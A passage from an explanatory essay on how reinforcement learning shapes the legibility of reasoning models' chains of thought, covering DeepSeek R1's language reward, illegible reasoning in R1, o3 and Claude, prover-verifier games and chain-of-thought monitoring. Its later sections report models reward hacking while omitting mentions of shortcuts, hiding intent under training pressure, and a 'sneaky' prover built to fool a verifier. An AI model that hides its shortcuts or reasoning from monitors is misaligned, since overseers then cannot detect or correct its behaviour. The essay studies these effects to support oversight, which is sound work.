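| R1-Zero | 77.9 | 88.1 | 75.8 | 50.0 | 46.6 |
| After stage 1 | 59.0 | 58.0 | 66.1 | 57.5 | 71.7 |
| After stage 2 | 74.0 | 73.9 | 70.7 | 63.5 | 72.0 |
| After stage 4 | 78.1 | 77.3 | 71.2 | 64.6 | 78.1 |
| R1 (after stage 5) | 79.8 | 78.8 | 71.5 | 65.9 | 83.3 |

Fine-tuning on the readable examples left the model 19 points behind R1-Zero on AIME, which DeepSeek attributes to the small number of examples. Later training stages made up the difference. R1 ended well ahead of R1-Zero in programming and following instructions, but 9 points behind on CNMO and 4 behind on GPQA. Readability may not be the reason R1 scored lower on those two. For example, R1-Zero could write responses of up to 65,536 tokens late in its training, twice the limit in R1's first round of reinforcement learning.

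### What the language reward does and costs

The reward is the share of words in the target language:

$$R_{\text{language}}=\frac{\text{words in the target language}}{\text{all words in the reasoning}}.$$

DeepSeek added a language consistency reward, equal to the fraction of words in the target language, to the other rewards. With a reward of 1 for accuracy, a correct response with 90% of its words in the target language gets 1.9, while a wrong response entirely in that language gets 1. Accuracy therefore matters more than language consistency whenever some responses to a question are right and others wrong.

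If all 16 responses are right, however, they may differ only in language, and GRPO magnifies that difference by dividing by the standard deviation. Suppose 15 responses are entirely in the target language and one is 90% in it. The mixed response gets a weight of about −3.9, and would get the same weight at 99%. Even slight mixing can therefore have a large effect on training when the model always gets a question right or always gets it wrong.

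The reward depends only on which language each word belongs to. "A punk sitting sitting on on a broken" would earn the full reward for English, so the reward doesn't penalize bad grammar or changed meanings.

DeepSeek tested the effect of the language reward on a much smaller, seven-billion-parameter model that it had trained to imitate R1's data. The model's language consistency gradually declined during reinforcement learning without the reward but stayed stable with it. Mathematics scores were about the same either way, and programming scores were slightly lower with the reward. The supplement plots these results but gives no exact figure for the drop in performance. This is weak evidence that keeping to one language makes a model reason worse, and it is little help in estimating how much the reward hurt R1's own performance.

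### How close is this to iterated learning?

Like seeded iterated learning, DeepSeek's pipeline trains a teacher on reward and then trains a student to imitate the teacher's output, though the details differ considerably. The pipeline does this twice. R1-Zero supplied most of the material for the first student, and the model from stage 2 was the teacher for the second.

| | Seeded iterated learning | DeepSeek-R1 |
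|---|---|---|
| Teacher's reward | Task success | Correct answers, with a language reward in stage 2 |
| Student's data | The teacher's most probable message for each input | Sampled responses that pass filters, plus other examples |
| Student's starting point | The previous student | The original base model |
| Length of imitation | 200 steps in the translation game | Two or three passes through 800,000 examples |
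| Generations | Many | Two |
| Final training of the model that writes | Imitation | Reinforcement learning |

When Lu and colleagues restarted each student from the pretrained weights, the task score soon stopped rising. DeepSeek also restarted from the base model, but its AIME score rose from 74.0% to 78.1%. The amount of imitation training probably explains much of the difference. DeepSeek's examples averaged about 5,355 tokens, so each pass covered about 4.3 billion tokens, enough for a student to recover most of what its teacher had learned.

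So much practice also gives the student ample opportunity to copy the teacher's bad habits. Lu and colleagues kept imitation short so that the student would not pick up those habits, whereas DeepSeek filtered out unwanted text. The filters can remove only what they test for, so a response that gave a word a private meaning would pass if it reached the right answer in one language and in short paragraphs.

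Ending with reinforcement learning also risks further drift. In the translation game, English began to deteriorate again as soon as Lu and colleagues stopped the imitation steps and trained on reward alone. DeepSeek kept the language reward in its last stage, which guards against language mixing but not other kinds of drift.

DeepSeek says it designed the pipeline to improve readability and broaden the model's skills. The January paper mentions "iterative training" in passing, but DeepSeek does not present its method as iterated learning. Its ablation removed only the language reward, so the results do not show how much the filtering or the fresh start contributed to R1's readability.

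### Does mixing languages help?

In *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning*, Li, Xin and colleagues (2025) counted how often models switched between Chinese and English while solving MATH500, a set of 500 math problems. They ignored formulas, which look the same in both languages. The table gives results for the Chinese version of the problems. QwQ is a family of reasoning models built on Qwen2.5.

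| Model | Outcome reward? | Problems with mixing | Switches per problem | Text not in Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | No | 8.8% | 0.36 | 0.23% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | Yes | 77.4% | 7.22 | 4.28% |
| QwQ-32B | Yes | 29.2% | 6.20 | 0.48% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | No | 8.4% | 0.39 | 0.08% |
| R1-Zero | Yes | 10.9% | 0.21 | 0.82% |
| R1 | Yes | 27.1% | 4.39 | 0.38% |

Language mixing was generally more common after outcome-based reinforcement learning, and it occurred mostly with non-English prompts. With English prompts, QwQ-32B-Preview mixed languages on only 0.6% of problems, and R1-Zero and R1 never did.

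R1-Zero mixed languages on fewer problems than R1, which seems to contradict DeepSeek's account. Li and colleagues suggest that this may be because they always took the most probable next token when decoding. The last column, however, fits DeepSeek's account better. R1-Zero switched rarely, but the share of its text in the other language was about twice R1's. DeepSeek's reward measures that share, which a few scattered English terms hardly change.

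In a separate small model, Li and colleagues found that language mixing increased during reinforcement learning. Mixed responses also tended to score higher than single-language responses to the same question, so GRPO would have made mixing more likely.

Many language switches have an obvious use. QwQ-32B-Preview inserted the English word "undefined" into Chinese reasoning, where it takes one token instead of two and is less ambiguous than the Chinese alternatives. It also used English for technical terms and stock phrases such as "Final Answer". Sometimes it changed language completely when it got stuck, though it often still failed to solve the problem.

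Li and colleagues tested whether mixing languages improved the answers by blocking all English words while QwQ-32B-Preview answered the Chinese problems. Accuracy fell by a statistically significant 5.6 percentage points. But on fill-in-the-blank questions from the Chinese college entrance exam, the same restriction improved accuracy. The researchers think the model reasons better in Chinese on such questions and switches to English out of habit.

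The 5.6-point drop probably overstates the value of mixing. Blocking a word the model was about to write forces it into an unfamiliar continuation, and this model had not been trained under the restriction. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the method itself may reduce performance. DeepSeek's language reward lets a model adapt during training, and mathematics scores hardly changed in that experiment.

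Li and colleagues also trained a small network to predict whether a switch would help or harm, then used it to block or force switches. Accuracy rose by 1.6 points on MATH500 and 2.9 on the exam questions, with standard deviations of 1.0 and 2.1 across five splits of the data. Oddly, a predictor trained on the exam questions helped more on MATH500, by 3.0 points, than one trained on MATH500 itself. These results fit the idea that some switches are useful, but only weakly support the researchers' conclusion that mixing is a deliberate strategy.

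How a model mixes languages seems to matter for accuracy. Across more than 80,000 pieces of reasoning, *Think Multilingual, Not Harder* (2026) found that correct answers were more common when switches preserved the meaning and the languages were more evenly mixed. Frequent switching was associated with wrong answers. These are correlations, and hard problems could cause both the switching and the mistakes.

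### DeepSeek's later models

DeepSeek still used the language reward in *DeepSeek-V3.2* (December 2025), combining it with an outcome reward and a length penalty for reasoning and agent tasks. It also extended the teacher-and-student arrangement by training separate specialists from one base model in areas such as mathematics, programming and web search. The specialists wrote training data for a general model, which DeepSeek then trained further with reinforcement learning. After learning from the specialists' data, the general model performed only slightly worse than they did, and the reinforcement learning closed the gap.

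For V3.2, DeepSeek added another safeguard. It generated training responses with top-p sampling, which excludes the least probable tokens at each step, and applied the same exclusions when calculating the training update. DeepSeek found that this combination helped keep the language consistent. This is likely because a stray word from another language often has a low probability, and reward cannot reinforce a word that the model never samples. By contrast, DeepSeek found that a weak KL penalty, or none, could work better in mathematics.

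DeepSeek (2026) released V4 on 24 April 2026. Its model card lists three reasoning modes but does not mention the language of the reasoning or a reward for it. DeepSeek says it again trained specialists with examples and reinforcement learning, but this time merged them by on-policy distillation. In this method, the student usually writes its own text and learns to match the teachers' probabilities for each token. This passes on more of a teacher's habits than training on a filtered set of finished responses does. In Lu and colleagues' toy game, students that matched full probabilities for too long picked up more of their teacher's drift.

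## Illegible reasoning in other trained models

*Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (Jose, 2025) reported that three of the 14 models tested, R1, R1-Zero and QwQ, often filled their reasoning with random words, nonsensical phrases and foreign characters, then gave a coherent final answer. This is a more serious problem than language mixing. The Claude models' reasoning was easier to read. People repeatedly cited the result in arguments over whether outcome reward makes reasoning less readable, but a later re-run suggests that much of R1's gibberish was caused by the company hosting the model.

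### Jose's test and the re-run

Jose gave R1 the first 100 questions from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science problems, without the multiple-choice options. R1 answered each question three times, and GPT-4o scored each chain of thought for illegibility, with higher scores for text that was harder to read. R1 averaged 4.30, R1-Zero 4.59 and QwQ 3.78. Across the 14 models, harder questions led to less legible reasoning, and larger models tended to reason less legibly than smaller ones trained the same way.

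R1's weights are public, so many companies run copies of it. Jose's requests went to a host called Targon. In *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, a researcher who writes as nostalgebraist ran the same code on the same questions with another host, Novita.

| | Targon (Jose) | Novita (re-run) |
|---|---|---|
| Average illegibility score | 4.31 | 2.28 |
| Responses scoring 3 or more | 79.3% | 33% |
| Responses scoring 5 or more | 34.9% | 0.5% |
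| Responses scoring 7 or more | 20.3% | 0% |
| Correct answers | 36.6% | 40.5% |
| Partly correct answers | 23.1% | 30.8% |
| Incorrect answers | 40.3% | 28.8% |

(Jose's paper gives a higher figure for scores of 7 or more, 29.4%, which nostalgebraist could not reproduce from the published data.)

The Targon reasoning included passages such as "Mom likes y'all base abstracts tot tern a and one". Nostalgebraist had seen similar "token soup" from other badly configured copies of R1, in final answers as well as in reasoning. The accuracy figures also suggest a fault at Targon. On the questions where Jose's three responses had averaged 7 or more for illegibility, 78% of the Targon answers were wrong, compared with 48% of the Novita answers. It isn't clear what Targon did differently. Both hosts seem to have stored the weights at the same reduced precision, so precision probably doesn't explain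 the difference.

Replying to *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, Jose found the argument convincing and agreed that the paper "doesn't substantiate some of its claims and conclusions with good evidence". Jose thought the QwQ results probably depended less on the host, but was not confident. Jose had also noticed that R1 was more legible at a low temperature, a sampling setting that makes a model favor more probable words.

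A fault of this kind could also make illegible reasoning more common on harder questions, because models write longer responses to them and the fault has more chances to occur. If a fault had a 1 in 10,000 chance of starting at each token and garbled everything after it, it would affect about 18% of 2,000-token responses and 63% of 10,000-token responses, even if training had not changed the model's language.

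The trend with size is doubtful for the R1 family as well. The smaller models that DeepSeek trained to imitate R1 averaged about 3.3 in Jose's test, between the 4.30 for R1 and the 2.28 from the re-run. Those smaller models may also have run on faulty hosts, so these numbers don't establish the true order.

The scores depend on the judge too. *What counts as illegible reasoning?* describes difficulties in reproducing illegible reasoning with open models and the limits of using a language model to detect it. It reports that different judges gave inconsistent scores, and suggests that they may have lowered scores for Chinese words that made sense in context. Jose had also heard that GPT-4o gave high illegibility scores to some reasoning that was readable but hard to follow.

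### What the 53% fall measures

In another experiment, Jose cut off the reasoning where it fell below a legibility threshold and had the model answer using only the legible part before the cut. Accuracy fell by 53%, which Jose took as a sign that the illegible parts contributed to the answer.

The 53% figure is probably a proportional fall, meaning that the model lost about half of its correct answers. Only 36.6% of the answers in the R1 run were fully correct initially, so accuracy could not have fallen by 53 percentage points.

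Cutting the reasoning short can remove legible steps along with the gibberish. Suppose a model solves a problem in ten steps and writes nonsense during the fifth. A cut there also removes steps six to ten, which may have been readable, and makes the model answer before it has finished. Accuracy would probably fall after a cut at the same point in fully legible reasoning too. The 53% figure doesn't show how much further it falls when the missing part is illegible.

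Illegible reasoning could also be "useful" in two different senses. It might be better than stopping early, which the cut-off experiment tests, or better than legible reasoning of the same length. The comparison between hosts in *R1 CoT illegibility revisited* bears on the second sense, and the legible version did better there. Jose pointed out in reply that both results could hold at once, and that a model getting any benefit from text that people can't monitor would still be a concern.

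Jose had also tested the second meaning, by sampling 100 responses to each of 100 questions. Overall, legibility barely correlated with correctness. The two were correlated on many individual questions, but positively on some and negatively on others.

### Strange vocabulary in o3

OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model from 2025, is better evidence of drift because OpenAI runs it on its own servers. Its published reasoning includes strings such as "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions". According to *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, o3's reasoning on a GPQA question typically starts odd but readable and soon degenerates into similar text, whereas a properly configured R1 writes long, fluent explanations throughout.

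The pattern extends beyond a few examples that researchers picked for their strangeness. Apollo Research, a safety lab that tested o3 with OpenAI, found that the word "overshadow" appeared up to 60,000 times as often in its reasoning as in ordinary web text. The unusual words were more common on GPQA than in tests of whether the model would deceive its developers, so they can't be a reaction to suspicious-looking scenarios.

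The repetition and the odd meanings may have separate causes. Researchers who compared versions of o3 from different stages of training say that most of the repetition appeared after safety training, when OpenAI fine-tuned the model on examples of reasoning. After reward training alone, the text was less repetitive but already used some terms in new senses, which kept changing as training continued. If they are right, outcome reward led to semantic drift in o3, and a later stage of supervised training added much of the structural drift. It would also mean that supervised training does not always pull a model back toward ordinary English.

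Excerpts from two later OpenAI models, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, contain some of the words that o3 used often, including "illusions" and "marinade". OpenAI might have trained these models on o3's reasoning, or all three might share a base model, but both explanations are conjecture.

### Anthropic's reports on Claude

Anthropic publishes a long report, called a system card, with each major model. In its June 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic described the model's reasoning as "somewhat denser and more difficult to interpret" than that of earlier models, with more jargon. This also applies to Claude Fable 5, the version for general release, because it has the same weights.

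Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, adds that a "drift into dense, illegible reasoning notation" had been a notable finding in Mythos 5's training, but does not repeat how often it happened. To look for the same drift in Opus 5, Anthropic used automated tools to summarize about 1.5 million task attempts from the last phase of training, across thousands of environments. Claude models then read about 400 transcripts in full, and a person checked the noteworthy claims.

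Opus 5 did not clearly show the drift. The closest cases were single words in a foreign script within otherwise coherent reasoning. The review also found some unexpected language switching and corrupted output, and people inside the company who tried early versions noticed occasional "glitchy" passages that changed language for a while. Summaries can hide such drift, though, because a model that summarizes awkward reasoning tends to turn it into clear English.

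Anthropic compares finished models with an automated audit in which one model tests another in about 3,200 simulated scenarios and a third scores the results. One score measures "illegible thinking", which the company defines as "un-human-like thinking text that is difficult to follow". Opus 5 had more illegible thinking than its predecessor, Opus 4.8, but less "unfaithful" thinking, meaning reasoning that would surprise someone who had seen only the model's output.

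Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports slightly more illegible thinking in the new model than in Opus 5, but less than in Mythos 5 and Claude Sonnet 5. Released models therefore show some illegible reasoning, but it has not increased steadily from one release to the next.

Sonnet 5 is an example of what a high score means in practice. *Claude Sonnet 5 Is Not Frontier But Has Its Uses* quotes the model's system card, in which Anthropic reports an increase in illegible thinking but says that this generally doesn't involve "fully inscrutable content". The card describes occasional, highly compressed passages that are somewhat hard to follow. Such passages are much more legible than o3's "disclaim disclaim".

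The audit scores rank the models but don't measure what share of their reasoning is illegible. Anthropic warns that the absolute numbers are hard to interpret because they depend on the choice of scenarios. Mythos 5 was also the judge in both audits, and it might score dense reasoning like its own leniently, although that is a guess.

### Testing the explanations

Sampling faults account for most of the gibberish in Jose's R1 data, but not for the illegible reasoning of o3 or Mythos 5, whose developers run their own models, or for DeepSeek's own report that R1-Zero was hard to read. A random fault should garble R1's final answers as well as its reasoning, but Jose found the answers coherent. This is probably because the answers are much shorter, so faults have fewer chances to occur.

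The explanation closest to the older experiments is that the language drifts without any benefit, and chance alone could start the drift. If the word "overshadow" happens to appear in two correct responses to a question and in none of the wrong ones, GRPO makes it more probable. The next batch may reverse the change, but nothing in the reward restores the word's ordinary frequency, so chance increases can accumulate.

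*Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* found that reward models of human preferences do not inherently favour legible reasoning, so scoring with them doesn't necessarily make reasoning more legible.

If the drift were due to chance, separate training runs should drift in different directions. The evidence fits this, with one vocabulary in OpenAI's models, a dense notation in Mythos 5 and neither in Opus 5. But these runs also differed in their data and methods, so they are a poor test. Chance also seems unlikely to have made "overshadow" thousands of times more common than it is on the web, so something probably favoured the word, even if it did not improve the answer.

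Training could have reinforced a phrase through correlation alone. If the phrase appears mainly in long responses, and long responses succeed more often on hard problems, reward will make it more common along with the extra reasoning. A phrase might also have marked a useful step early in training and remained after it stopped being useful. In either case, removing the phrase should not lower accuracy.

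This explanation, that the habits are left over from training, fits repetition best. One OpenAI model wrote the same 14-word phrase 14 times before moving on, and it is hard to see what the last few copies could have added. If o3's repetition came mostly from safety training, o3 also didn't need the repetition to learn to solve problems. The explanation fits o3's new word senses less well, because a term with a consistent new meaning may carry information.

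Compression is the most natural explanation for Claude's dense passages. Many developers penalize long reasoning to save money, and a model can respond by dropping words or inventing abbreviations, much as people do in private notes. The model could still find such reasoning useful even if nobody else could follow it. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* examined about 90,000 chains of thought from 12 models and found that the best performers were among the least legible, as we would expect if they were compressing their reasoning. Another possible explanation is that better models skip steps that a weaker reader needs.

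However, text that looks compressed doesn't always use fewer tokens, the units a model reads and writes. One researcher examined how DeepSeek-V3.2, which DeepSeek trained with a length penalty, reasoned about puzzles involving animal names. As the reasoning went on, the model dropped verbs and the spaces after commas, and it shortened the names. But shortening "Dog" to "Dg" or "Fish" to "Fs" turned one token into two. One passage took 92 tokens in the model's shorthand and 89 with the full words restored.

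The researcher concluded that the model was imitating human shorthand from its training data. An error in one Chinese phrase supports this. A model used a wrong character that sounds the same as the right one, a mistake people make on keyboards that convert phonetic spelling into characters. A model doesn't type, so it most likely learned the error from human text. Length penalties could still have favoured the terse style, since dropping whole words saves tokens. The comparison of 92 and 89 tokens also comes from only one passage.

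Two Anthropic models that came after Mythos 5 are evidence that better reasoning doesn't have to be denser. According to Anthropic, Mythos 5.1 outperformed Mythos 5 on most tests of ability, yet had less illegible thinking. Opus 5 was comparable to Mythos 5 on many tests and also had less illegible thinking. Density may still have helped Mythos 5.

Jose also mentions steganography, in which a model hides a message inside text that appears to be something else. None of the evidence here points to it. If R1's gibberish had concealed useful reasoning, the responses containing it should have done better, but 42 of the 60 most illegible responses in Jose's data ended in a wrong answer.

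### Why Claude stayed more readable

Researchers disagree about why Claude's reasoning has been closer to ordinary English than o3's. Some argue that Anthropic's training kept it that way. The company has said that it applied reward directly to the reasoning of its models before Claude 4.5. Later models did not receive this direct reward, but they first learned from reasoning that the earlier models had written. For several recent models, the system that assigned rewards also accidentally received the reasoning in some training episodes. On this view, outcome reward causes semantic drift by default, and Claude is not an exception, since it never trained on outcomes alone.

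Others reply that o3 is the unusual case. They find that Gemini, Grok, Qwen, DeepSeek, GLM and Kimi models reason in something fairly close to ordinary English, even though several of these models are more capable than o3. They consider even R1-Zero much easier to read than o3. They suspect that legibility depends on messy details of training, especially how a model reasons when reward training begins. A model that starts with clear reasoning may keep reasoning clearly.

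The first group answers that most companies don't disclose whether they trained on their models' reasoning, so legible models from those companies don't disprove drift by default. This is a fair point, but it makes the theory hard to test. If every illegible model counts as evidence for the theory, and every legible one might have had an undisclosed countermeasure, no observation of a finished model can count against the theory.

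The accidental exposure of reasoning to graders is the weakest part of the anchoring argument. It favours readable English only if graders score such English higher, and these graders had no instructions about what to do with the reasoning. Safety training on examples of reasoning seems to have made o3 more repetitive, so training on the reasoning text doesn't reliably improve it either.

Learning from an earlier model's reasoning is a more plausible anchor, and both groups can accept it. It resembles the imitation step in seeded iterated learning. Imitation could also pass on unwanted traits, which is how some researchers explain the return of o3's vocabulary in GPT-5. Imitation at the start alone may not be enough. Lu and colleagues' small translation networks needed it repeatedly, but a large language model may keep its style for much longer.

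Simple accounts of Claude's readability have trouble explaining Mythos 5, an Anthropic model whose reasoning drifted during training. Anthropic's later models had more legible reasoning, but the cause could be a deliberate fix, a change in the training tasks or luck. A fair test would train copies of one base model on the same tasks and vary only how the reasoning text is treated. One copy would start from legible examples, another would have a grader that sees its reasoning, and a third would have neither. Neither side has such a comparison for Claude, so the role of anchoring there remains conjecture.

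## Rewarding reasoning for being readable

The dispute over Claude's readability partly concerns what happens when a reward covers the reasoning text as well as the answer. OpenAI trained a model to write solutions that a weaker model could check, and people found the solutions easier to judge. In a Google training run, a penalty for shortcuts covered the written reasoning, and the model mentioned its shortcuts less often without taking fewer of them.

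### A strong writer and a weak checker

In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) set up a game between two language models from the GPT-4 family. The *prover* writes solutions to grade-school math problems, and the *verifier* scores each solution for correctness. In the main experiment, the verifier had about a thousandth of the prover's pretraining compute.

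The prover plays one of two roles, depending on its prompt. In the helpful role, it earns reward for correct solutions that convince the verifier. In the sneaky role, it earns reward for incorrect solutions that do. Each round of training goes as follows:

1. A verifier learns to score correct solutions above incorrect ones. Its examples come from the original prover and the provers of all earlier rounds.
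2. A prover trains in both roles by reinforcement learning while this verifier stays fixed.
3. The new prover's solutions join the examples for the next verifier.

Both models restart from their original weights every round, so only the verifier's examples change. The goal has two parts. *Completeness* means the helpful prover is always correct and the verifier always accepts its solutions. *Soundness* means no prover of the same kind can get an incorrect solution accepted. Kirchner and colleagues prove that an equilibrium of an idealized version of the game has both properties, but real training can only approximate that equilibrium.

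For each problem, the prover writes a batch of solutions in one role. If $V'$ is a solution's score minus the batch average, the helpful prover's reward is

$$R=\begin{cases}V' & \text{if } V'>0 \text{ and the solution is correct,}\\ -V' & \text{if } V'>0 \text{ and the solution is incorrect,}\\ -1 & \text{if } V'\le 0.\end{cases}$$

The sneaky prover is rewarded by the same rule, with "correct" and "incorrect" swapped. The helpful prover gets −1 for a correct solution that scores just below average, but −0.5 for an incorrect one that scores half a point above average. The rule therefore puts being convincing ahead of being correct. With the opposite priority, the two provers quickly developed different styles, and the researchers suspect that the verifier then learned to recognize those styles instead of checking the mathematics.

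### The effect on human checkers

For comparison, Kirchner and colleagues trained the same prover only on whether its answers were correct. Its solutions got longer as it solved each problem in several ways, and later became largely unintelligible, although the answers were still right. This happened despite a small KL penalty.

The researchers then gave 75 contractors 45 seconds per solution to decide whether it was correct. According to OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), the contractors took longer on the highly optimized solutions and made nearly twice as many errors as on less optimized ones. Their accuracy fell most on problems that the model could not reliably solve, where a human check would be most useful.

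This is more direct evidence than an AI judge's scores, such as those in Jose's test of R1, that outcome reward can harm legibility. But some of the errors may come from the length of the solutions, since long text is harder to check under a strict time limit even if every sentence is clear.

After the helpful prover was trained with the verifier, the contractors judged its solutions as accurately as they had judged the starting model's. But the prover's own accuracy rose about half as much as it had under correctness training, a loss researchers call the *legibility tax*.

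One sample problem asks for the age of Shawna's father. He is five times as old as Shawna, who is three times as old as Aliya, who is 3. The starting model solved it in two short steps. After five rounds of the game, the prover's solution named each quantity before calculating it and restated that Aliya is 3. In this example, the more readable solution was also more explicit and somewhat repetitive.

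The experiment doesn't show how much better the game is than stopping correctness training earlier. The researchers tested people on only two checkpoints of the correctness-only model, and they acknowledge that an earlier one might have been less accurate but more legible. The frontier that Noukhovitch and colleagues recommend, with legibility plotted at every level of accuracy, would show the difference.

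### Is the verifier a fixed receiver?

The verifier stays fixed while the prover trains, so the prover learns to exploit the verifier, much as senders exploited fixed receivers in the picture games. In the early rounds, the sneaky prover found incorrect solutions that the verifier scored as high as the helpful prover's correct ones. The next verifier trained on these solutions, labelled as incorrect, so the same trick no longer worked. The sneaky prover needed more and more training to find another.

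Retraining a receiver normally lets it co-adapt with the sender. The game discourages this because training rewards the verifier for judging solutions accurately, not for accepting them. The sneaky prover can also copy any private signal. Suppose the helpful prover began its correct solutions with "First" and the verifier learned to accept solutions that did so. The sneaky prover could then earn reward by starting its incorrect solutions with "First", and the next verifier would learn to ignore the word.

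Each prover faces only one verifier, so it doesn't have to satisfy several readers. But the verifier learns from many provers, which resembles the buffer of past senders that Gupta and colleagues used. Training on past provers makes the verifier harder to fool, but it doesn't guarantee that words keep their ordinary meanings. If the provers and the verifier all used "punk" for "child", a new verifier could learn that meaning from the examples. Restarting the verifier from its original weights biases it toward human mathematical writing, but only tests with people can show whether this is enough.

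The verifier's size also matters. When the verifier had a ten-thousandth of the prover's compute, training became unstable and the solutions degenerated. One solution to the problem about Shawna's father began with "First, let us define some useful concepts", continued with repeated promises of more definitions, and ended with an answer in dollars. This seems to be both structural and semantic drift. When the verifier was as large as the prover, accuracy was high but legibility was poor, and the verifier did not become harder to fool. Kirchner and colleagues suggest that a prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a model like itself, though they can't rule out poorly chosen training settings as the cause.

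A verifier can safely stay fixed if it never accepts a wrong answer. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) gives the example of Self-Proving Models, in which a trained model has to convince a hand-specified verifier. This verifier must be sound against every possible prover, as the Lean proof checker is. A neural network that reads English can't be guaranteed sound, which is why it is repeatedly retrained during the game.

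Retraining the verifier may not be enough to make solutions easier for people to judge. In another version of the game, the prover had no roles and its reward was the verifier's score. The verifiers generally became harder to fool, but people did not become significantly better at judging the solutions. This result comes from a pilot study with ten contractors, who saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or fatigue may have affected it. In the same pilot, people got worse at spotting the sneaky prover's errors as training continued.

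### A separate model for the explanation

Kirchner and colleagues suspected that requiring one text to serve as both working and explanation had increased the legibility tax. Kim and Lee (2026) separated the two in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*. They first trained a *solver* only to get correct answers, then froze it. A second model, the *translator*, learned to turn the solver's working into a checkable solution with the same answer. A sneaky version of the translator wrote solutions that supported incorrect answers, and the verifier trained on solutions from both translators.

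The solver got 57.0% of grade-school math problems right, and the translator's versions got 56.9%. A prover trained in a game like Kirchner and colleagues' got only 22.3%. This gap probably exaggerates the benefit of the separate translator, because the ordinary game reduced accuracy much less in the original experiment. Kim and Lee put accuracy there at 60% with the game and 80% with correctness training, a drop of a quarter, whereas accuracy fell by about three fifths in their own version of the game. They point out that their prover could not reason before writing its solution, which may be another main cause of the loss.

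They did not test the translations on people, but observed that the text generally became shorter and more structured over the rounds. They call a translation "faithful" if it reaches the solver's answer, and 99.8% of the translations did. A faithful translation can still give an argument the solver never used, which would help a person check the answer but not find out how the solver reached it.

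### The Gemini penalty

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, separate from any production model, in which a penalty for *reward hacking* (earning the reward without doing the task as intended) accidentally applied to the written reasoning.

*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the main figures. Terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent during training, while features of the solutions associated with hacking became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end.

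The 61% fall measures how often the model used certain terms, not how many shortcuts it acknowledged. The share of shortcuts it acknowledged fell from 88.8% to 63.6%, so it still mentioned most of them. If the number of shortcuts rose by 26%, in line with the features of the solutions, there would be 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. The unmentioned ones would rise from about 11 to 46, while the acknowledged ones would fall only from about 89 to 80. The model may have discussed the acknowledged ones more briefly or in different words.

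In a comparable run without the penalty on visible reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This supports Google's conclusion that the penalty caused the decline, although this is only one comparison between small runs. The size of the effect may vary between models. Cheng reports that Gemini models are better than OpenAI's at controlling what they write in their reasoning, which might make them stop mentioning a topic sooner when it is penalized.

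*The Most Forbidden Technique* describes a similar finding from an earlier OpenAI study, in which models learned to hide their intent in the chain of thought when training put enough pressure on it.

Among the kinds of drift in the older experiments, this is closest to Lu and colleagues' functional drift. The reasoning can stay grammatical and every word can keep its ordinary meaning, so a legibility test could miss the change completely.

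### Form and content

A reward for form depends on how clearly the model expresses its reasoning, and a reward for content depends on what reasoning it expresses. We can tell them apart by comparing two equally clear chains of thought, only one of which mentions a shortcut. A pure reward for form gives both the same score.

Suppose a shortcut always earns a task reward of 1, while an honest attempt earns 0.6 on average. The table shows the effect of adding either a bonus of 0.2 for clear reasoning or a penalty of 0.5 for mentioning a shortcut. All three chains of thought are equally clear.

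| Behaviour | Task reward | With clarity bonus | With penalty for mentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest attempt | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Shortcut, mentioned | 1.0 | 1.2 | 0.5 |
| Shortcut, not mentioned | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.0 |

Leaving the shortcut out of the reasoning brings no advantage under the bonus, but is worth 0.5 under the penalty. Neither change makes the honest attempt the best choice, because the shortcut still earns a higher task reward. To change that, developers would have to fix the task or how they score its outcome.

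DeepSeek's language-consistency reward depends only on which language the words belong to, so it is close to a pure reward for form. DeepSeek also used a harmlessness reward, which applied to the content of R1's reasoning as well as its final summary.

In the prover-verifier game, a solution scores well if it convinces the verifier that the answer is correct, so "I am guessing here" would probably lower the score however clearly the prover wrote it. That matters little in a finished solution, whose purpose is to support an answer, but the same reward could discourage a model from admitting doubt in a chain of thought that people monitor. Kirchner and colleagues suggest a separate translator partly because of a related concern, that optimizing the chain of thought might make a model more likely to hide its intentions.

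A reward that measures only form can still change what a model includes. For example, a model penalized for length may skip steps. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* ranked 12 models on five measures and found that none was in the top three on all of them. Gemma-3-12B wrote the shortest reasoning but came seventh for how well weaker models could use it to reach the right answer. Kimi-K2-Thinking came first on that measure, although its reasoning was among the longest and most repetitive. Rewarding brevity as a stand-in for readability could therefore make reasoning less useful to a weaker reader.

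More accurate models tended to be less useful to weaker models, but the correlation was weak (−0.39). Kimi-K2-Thinking and R1, for example, were among the four most accurate models and ranked first and third for usefulness.

### Keeping rewards away from the reasoning

Developers who don't want to reward the content of a model's reasoning can hide the reasoning from whatever assigns the reward. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes several failures to do this. One technical error exposed the reasoning to the reward function in about 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview, and also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. An earlier, separate error affected fewer than 0.01% of samples for Opus 4.6. The reasoning of the older Opus 4 was also exposed, apparently because Anthropic had not clearly decided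 whether to avoid this.

Redwood Research estimates that inspecting 100 random inputs to the reward function would probably have caught the larger error. If 8% of inputs contain reasoning, the chance that 100 samples include none is about 1 in 4,000. If only 0.01% do, the same inspection would miss the error about 99% of the time. Redwood Research also proposes an automatic test that changes only the reasoning and checks whether the reward changes.

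A similar test could check a reward that is meant to cover only form. A developer would change what the reasoning reveals while keeping it equally clear, and the reward should stay the same. It would be hard to judge whether the two versions are equally clear, because the judge would normally be another language model that also responds to content.

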